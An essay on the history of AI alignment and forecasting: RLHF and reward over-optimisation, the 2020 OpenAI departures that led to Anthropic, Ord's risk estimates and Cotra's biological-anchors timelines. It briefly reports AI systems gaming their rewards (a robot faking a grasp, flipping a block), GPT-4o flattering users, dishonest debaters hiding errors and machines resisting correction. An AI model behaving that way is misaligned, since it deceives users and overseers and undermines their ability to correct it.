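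A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes on text unlike the examples it was trained on. Reinforcement learning trains the summarising model to score highly, so with enough training it learns to produce text that the reward model wrongly favours. The same thing happened with ROUGE, but sooner and at a lower level of quality. The learned reward was therefore a better target than ROUGE, but people still had to check the results and decide when to stop training.

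Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely by using a large reward model in place of human judges. The true score rose and then fell along a predictable curve, and with larger reward models the decline began later in training. In their experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the true score reached at a given distance from the starting model, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

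### From backflips to ChatGPT

Search engines had long used people's choices to learn how to rank results. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents in simulated worlds. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the desired behaviour. After about 900 such choices, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp a ball, learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball.

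Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper, and his website calls him the "co-inventor" of the method. He became OpenAI's vice-president of research and also co-wrote the summarisation paper.

OpenAI next applied the method to requests of every kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that about 40 contractors helped train. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method's inventors had developed it largely for safety, but it also made language models far easier to sell. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, used the same method with small changes to the data.

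Developers have since added other kinds of reward. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI, described "constitutional AI", in which a model judges answers against written principles, replacing many human judgments. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. It avoided learned reward models for that stage because models tended to exploit them during large-scale training, but still used them to teach R1 to be helpful and harmless. Developers still use human preferences in training, particularly where no program can check an answer.

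Over-optimisation has also remained a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. RLHF also depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Stiennon and colleagues named tasks that people cannot easily judge as the next problem to solve, and that problem is harder now that models can do work few people can check.

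### Other experiments of 2020, and a book

Several other groups were studying what networks learn and how training goes wrong. In March Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began the "Circuits" thread in the journal Distill. They traced how an image-recognition network combined its detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars, and found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In April OpenAI released Microscope, a public collection of images showing what the neurons in eight vision networks respond to. The same month, DeepMind researchers discussed about 60 cases of "specification gaming", in which a system achieves its goal as written but not as intended. One robot arm, rewarded for the height of a red block's underside, flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS,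 a data set of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict people's moral judgments, though a model may predict them well without acting on them. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano had people test "debate", a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. By December they had found a serious obstacle, which was that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knew it contained an error but could not say where.

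Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which came out in October, introduced much of this research to general readers. Christian, an American science writer, interviewed about a hundred people for it. The first part covers systems already in use, such as the software that American courts use to predict reoffending. It also describes a model from the 1990s that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given such patients intensive care. The second part is about reinforcement learning and its roots in psychology, and the third is about machines that learn what people want by watching or asking them, including the backflipping robot. Christian treats unfair software and the possible loss of control over advanced AI as parts of one problem, although the researchers who worried about each often had little contact at the time.

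The Wall Street Journal called the book "nuanced and captivating", and the journalist Ezra Klein thought it was the best book he had read on the technical and moral questions of AI. In 2022 it won a science communication award from the US National Academies.

### Who left OpenAI

On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after four and a half years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the GPT-3 API, took charge of research, product and partnerships. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI's focus on safety had "never been stronger".

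The notice named nobody else, so readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, compiled a list in the comments on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Olah and Jack Clark, the head of policy, had announced their departures on Twitter. Gwern reported that Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, had also left, along with Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan, who had worked on the scaling laws. LinkedIn profiles suggest that Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell left between December and February.

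One commenter took the news as a sign that OpenAI was making AI riskier, and said that much now depended on Christiano and his team. At the end of January 2021 Christiano announced that he had left too. When another commenter wondered what alignment research remained at the company, someone replied that Jan Leike, the second author of the 2017 paper, had just joined to lead it. OpenAI continued the work and produced InstructGPT. But Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

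Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in April 2021. It began with theoretical work on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, and later set up a team under Barnes to test models for dangerous abilities. That team became the independent organisation METR in 2023. Most of the others who left went to Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and their colleagues founded in 2021. That May, it announced that it had raised $124 million to build more reliable general AI systems.

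### Why they left

In its notice, OpenAI gave hardly any reason for the departures except that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". It also quoted Amodei telling his co-workers that "we share the same goal". Press reports soon gave another explanation. In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes a report citing two people familiar with the split, who traced it to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's 2019 investment.

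In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei says it is false that the group left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or because it disliked commercialisation, and points out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He says what mattered was how a company did these things, and whether safety was more than, roughly in his words, "something we just say because it helps with recruiting".

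His account has since become blunter. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that he and his co-founders had believed that larger models would keep improving and that such powerful technology had to be developed "in the right way". He said that OpenAI's leaders were beginning to accept the first point, but he doubted that they were serious about the second. In a Bloomberg interview that June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that there had been disagreements about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said he had left because he could not trust the people in charge, and he spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Daniela Amodei was milder at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) the same year: "We were running towards something versus running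 away from something."

Reporters have found quarrels about power and credit as well. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe years of conflict between Amodei and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project and felt that Altman played down his contributions. At one point Altman accused the Amodeis of organising complaints about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. He might have asked to report to the board because he distrusted Altman or because he wanted more power.

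Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people, traced the distrust to 2017, according to a Chinese summary by Long Yue (龙玥), *一场改变AI格局的决裂*. Roose reported that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had proposed raising money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. In an email that December, Amodei objected that the plan would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling artificial general intelligence to any country. Amodei later complained that Altman had given him an incomplete list of customers approved for GPT-3's private trial.

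Amodei's distrust of OpenAI dates from his time there, although he now runs its main rival and so has a reason to describe it harshly. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI drew on more than 200 pages of notes that he took while he worked there. His denial that commerce was the issue fits a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, which Hagey and Jin describe. In it he contrasted companies that try to improve the world by selling products with companies that work on safety for the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% the first and 75% the second. OpenAI's forecast that the new project would concentrate on research rather than products did not hold for long. By June 2026, Amodei's Bloomberg interviewer put Anthropic's valuation at nearly a trillion dollars.

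## Forecasts of 2020: biological anchors and the risk estimate in The Precipice

The people who left OpenAI that winter thought very powerful AI might come soon and might be dangerous. Two works from 2020 quantified these possibilities. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely AI was to ruin humanity's future in his book *The Precipice*. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI might transform the world in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were her technical advisers, though she stressed that the conclusions were her own.

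### Ord's one in ten

Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Unaligned AI accounted for most of this risk, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together at about one in 10,000.

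Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them. His one-in-ten estimate for AI covers all three outcomes, not only the chance that AI kills everyone.

Ord reached the figure without a model, starting from what he took to be the general view of AI researchers, that there was about an even chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His one-in-ten estimate for AI therefore implies about a one in five chance that things go irreversibly wrong if someone builds such a system. He took that seriously because nobody knew how to give a machine human values, and a machine with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. He had already allowed for people making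 more effort as the danger becomes clearer. Without that, he thought the total risk would be nearer one in three. He also warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means about 3% to 30%.

Surveys gave Ord some support for the even chance, but the one in five is a judgment. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy tried to break that judgment into steps. He multiplied six probabilities to get about 5%. The first was a 65% chance that advanced, planning AI would be feasible by 2070. Another was a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still wanted to use. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the extra steps had not made the answer much more stable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.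 Ord said in a 2024 lecture that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw changes in both directions for AI. For example, language models had absorbed a good deal about human values from text, but companies were now racing one another.

### How much compute a transformative model would need

Cotra released her report in September. In her post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs widely. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train one such model with 2020 algorithms, and then the year somebody could afford it.

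The human brain was her main reference point. Carlsmith had estimated, also in 2020, that it does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Cotra used 10^15 as a central figure. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, since human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. At the ratio of computation to parameters usual in neural networks, this gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The compute for training is then

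training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's computation per "subjective second" (the time it takes to process what a person would in one second), P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it must learn from. Cotra's central values were about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once. A model learning to run a company might have to wait years.

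One of Cotra's examples shows how much H matters. Suppose a model has to learn to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does, in about an hour each. She guessed that a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain might manage it, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 6 × 10^10 hour-long data points, and so about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $200 million in 2020. On this account, cost alone could explain why nobody had trained such a model.

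Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. People learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do, and evolution took many generations, each months or years long, to produce that ability. Training a machine to learn as efficiently might also require feedback over months or years. Developers might avoid this by having people reward promising steps along the way or by breaking long tasks into short ones. Such long feedback might also be unnecessary if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore used three ranges of horizon length, with midpoints of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year, and added three anchors of other kinds.

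| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
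| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself. A 2022 visual summary by the research group Epoch AI gives medians about ten times higher for the short horizon and about ten times lower for the long one, with weights of 15% and 20%.

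The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than children, and then ruled out or gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. If so little compute were enough, she reasoned, somebody would probably have built transformative AI or at least made a lot of money trying. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm that does perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

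### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra's second step projected three trends:

- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a ceiling. For the medium horizon it would halve every two years and fall by a factor of 1,000 at most.
- **Prices.** A dollar would buy twice as much compute every two and a half years, until it bought about a million times as much.
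- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, a share comparable to that of projects such as the atomic bomb.

Combining the two steps gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the near term, because unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too low for later years, because researchers would have had time to find other approaches.

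Under the medium-horizon anchor, the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a model needing 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 11 orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, closing that gap takes 11 / log10(g) years. Growth of 3.6 times a year would take about 20 years, which points to 2040. Growth of 10.7 times a year would take less than 11 years, which points to 2031.

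Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows about sixfold a year from GPT-3 until 2025, because spending catches up quickly. After that, the three trends together multiply it by about 2.6 a year. By the early 2040s, spending reaches its limit and algorithmic progress reaches the thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor, so growth slows to less than 1.4 times a year. By this rough estimate, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable in about 2044. The overall median is later because more than a third of the weight is on more expensive possibilities, including the 10% for which she assumed no transformative AI this century.

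### Economic history and DeepMind's results

David Roodman, also of Open Philanthropy, reached a similar date in June without considering computers at all. "Modeling the Human Trajectory" fits a growth equation to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. Leaving out the random shocks he added, output Y follows

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

If B is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite after 1 / (B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. With 3% growth and B equal to 1, that would take 33 years. Roodman's fit had a positive B and a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. Since that cannot happen, he took the result as a sign that the economy could be unstable and that growth would have to hit some limit. The main objection is that world growth has slowed since the 1960s, while the equation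 predicts that it should have risen. The figures for ancient output are also largely guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, translated Roodman's result into a median of 2037 for transformative AI, but Roodman's equation does not distinguish AI from other causes of growth.

DeepMind produced some of the year's best-known results. In March its Agent57 beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. In December it published MuZero in Nature. MuZero mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It searches many moves ahead and then trains itself to reach the same conclusions faster, an approach Cotra listed among the ways to turn a long-horizon problem into a short one. In November AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had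 once used this problem to illustrate the power of superintelligence, and he took the result as proof that solving it didn't require superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's whole approach in an essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes it at length in his review (Alexander (2022), *Biological Anchors*). Yudkowsky recalled that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Computers reached that level on time, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the mistake was comparing brains and computers in the first place. He argued that nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers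 will run on 20 watts, as a brain does, and that computation seems a better guide only because people know less about how brains use it.

He also doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent the effect of new ideas. If algorithmic progress merely halved the compute needed every couple of years, the methods of 2006 would have matched those of 2021 when given about 50 times as much compute, and they plainly would not have. He expected new methods to bring AI earlier than Cotra's date.

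Defenders replied that new methods often matter because they can make use of more compute. In the discussion that Alexander reproduces, the researcher Mark Xu suggested that old and new algorithms perform similarly on small computers, but the old ones soon stop improving as compute grows. According to Christiano's figures for chess, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, and modern hardware could have won it at less than a thousandth of the cost. But 1995 software could not have reached the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware. The relative importance of hardware and software therefore depends on which year's performance is being matched, which weakens the case for any single rate of algorithmic progress, including Cotra's.

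Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. Her report estimated when it might become affordable to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with the algorithms of 2020, but she did not claim that anyone would really build it that way. Karnofsky thought the report's firmest conclusion was that even some very demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century. This is a good defence of the report as a rough upper limit on the date of transformative AI. It is a weaker defence of the median estimate, because if cheaper methods are likely, the true date should be earlier than the one the crude method gives.

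Nostalgebraist, who had been sceptical of GPT-3, argued that if Moore's law continues for long enough, even evolution's compute becomes affordable, so most of the report's modelling adds little to the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist also noticed that the algorithm forecast rested mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she expected progress on a broad task to be harder, and she admitted that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any of the model's other three main components.

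### How the forecast has held up

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. One reason was that automating AI research might be enough to start the transformation, and much of that research is programming, where feedback comes quickly. She had also become less convinced that training would need very long horizons. Hobbhahn reworked her inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (November 2022) and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. He expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed, and thought her forecast was overconfident because it treated the growth rates as fixed numbers. In a published discussion in November 2023, Cotra gave a median of about 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, or until about 2036.

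Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the speed of algorithmic progress. Spending and chip prices had stayed fairly close to her projections. But algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times or so she had expected. The image-recognition benchmark behind her estimate was an easy one on which most of the gains had already come, and progress at the frontier was faster. Longer training runs added a little more. He wrote that effective compute had grown overall by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

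The 10.7 is the product of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms, so 3.6 appears in Alexander's account both as the actual growth in physical compute and as the total growth Cotra expected. Her own assumptions average close to that, about 3.2 a year from 2020 to 2040, but most of it comes from the rapid growth before 2025. Alexander took his figures from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 report card by John Crox on a later model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. Davidson's model extended Cotra's to cover AI speeding up its own development, and put the median date for artificial general intelligence at 2043. With the newer growth figures, Crox got 2030.

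Alexander's explanation also leaves out Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic gains, which was as much a part of her error about algorithms as the rate of improvement she assumed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its thousandfold ceiling in a little over six years, and the model would still not become affordable until about 2044. Without the ceiling, the same rate gives a date of about 2032, even with Cotra's original figures for prices and spending.

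That February, a critic on LessWrong replied that Alexander was too kind and that the method itself had failed. Averaging several estimates removes random errors only if they all estimate the right quantity, and the number of nematodes in prehistoric seas has no obvious bearing on when engineers will build AI. Alexander had argued that the strangest anchors cancel out, since keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the answer. The critic saw that as a reason to distrust the reasoning behind the others. The critic also argued that letting models think for longer before they answer, a practice that spread from 2024, was the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander thought the change was too small to explain the error.

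David Schneider-Joseph made a narrower point, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra based her comparison between machines and brains partly on examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so it is unclear why the result should describe the algorithms of 2020 in particular. The choice of year matters because Cotra counts all later gains from algorithms from 2020.

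The concept of horizon length has held up better than the values assigned to it. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token, with almost immediate feedback, yet they can do work that takes much longer. This favours the shorter horizons, and so an earlier date than Cotra's. Alexander argued that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people hours without having transformed the world. However, this argument confuses the length of a task a model can complete with the length of feedback it needs in training.

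Kokotajlo has said that he got a median of about 2030 when he put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet soon after its release. He still thought the report was the best work on the subject, and compared it to a climate model that lets people enter their own assumptions. Critics reply that a model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in mostly returns its user's opinions. Both descriptions fit, but the spreadsheet did make people state their assumptions as numbers that others could check, and six years of data have shown which of Cotra's were wrong. The data have not yet shown whether any of the anchors was right, because growth of 30% a year had not begun by December 2026.
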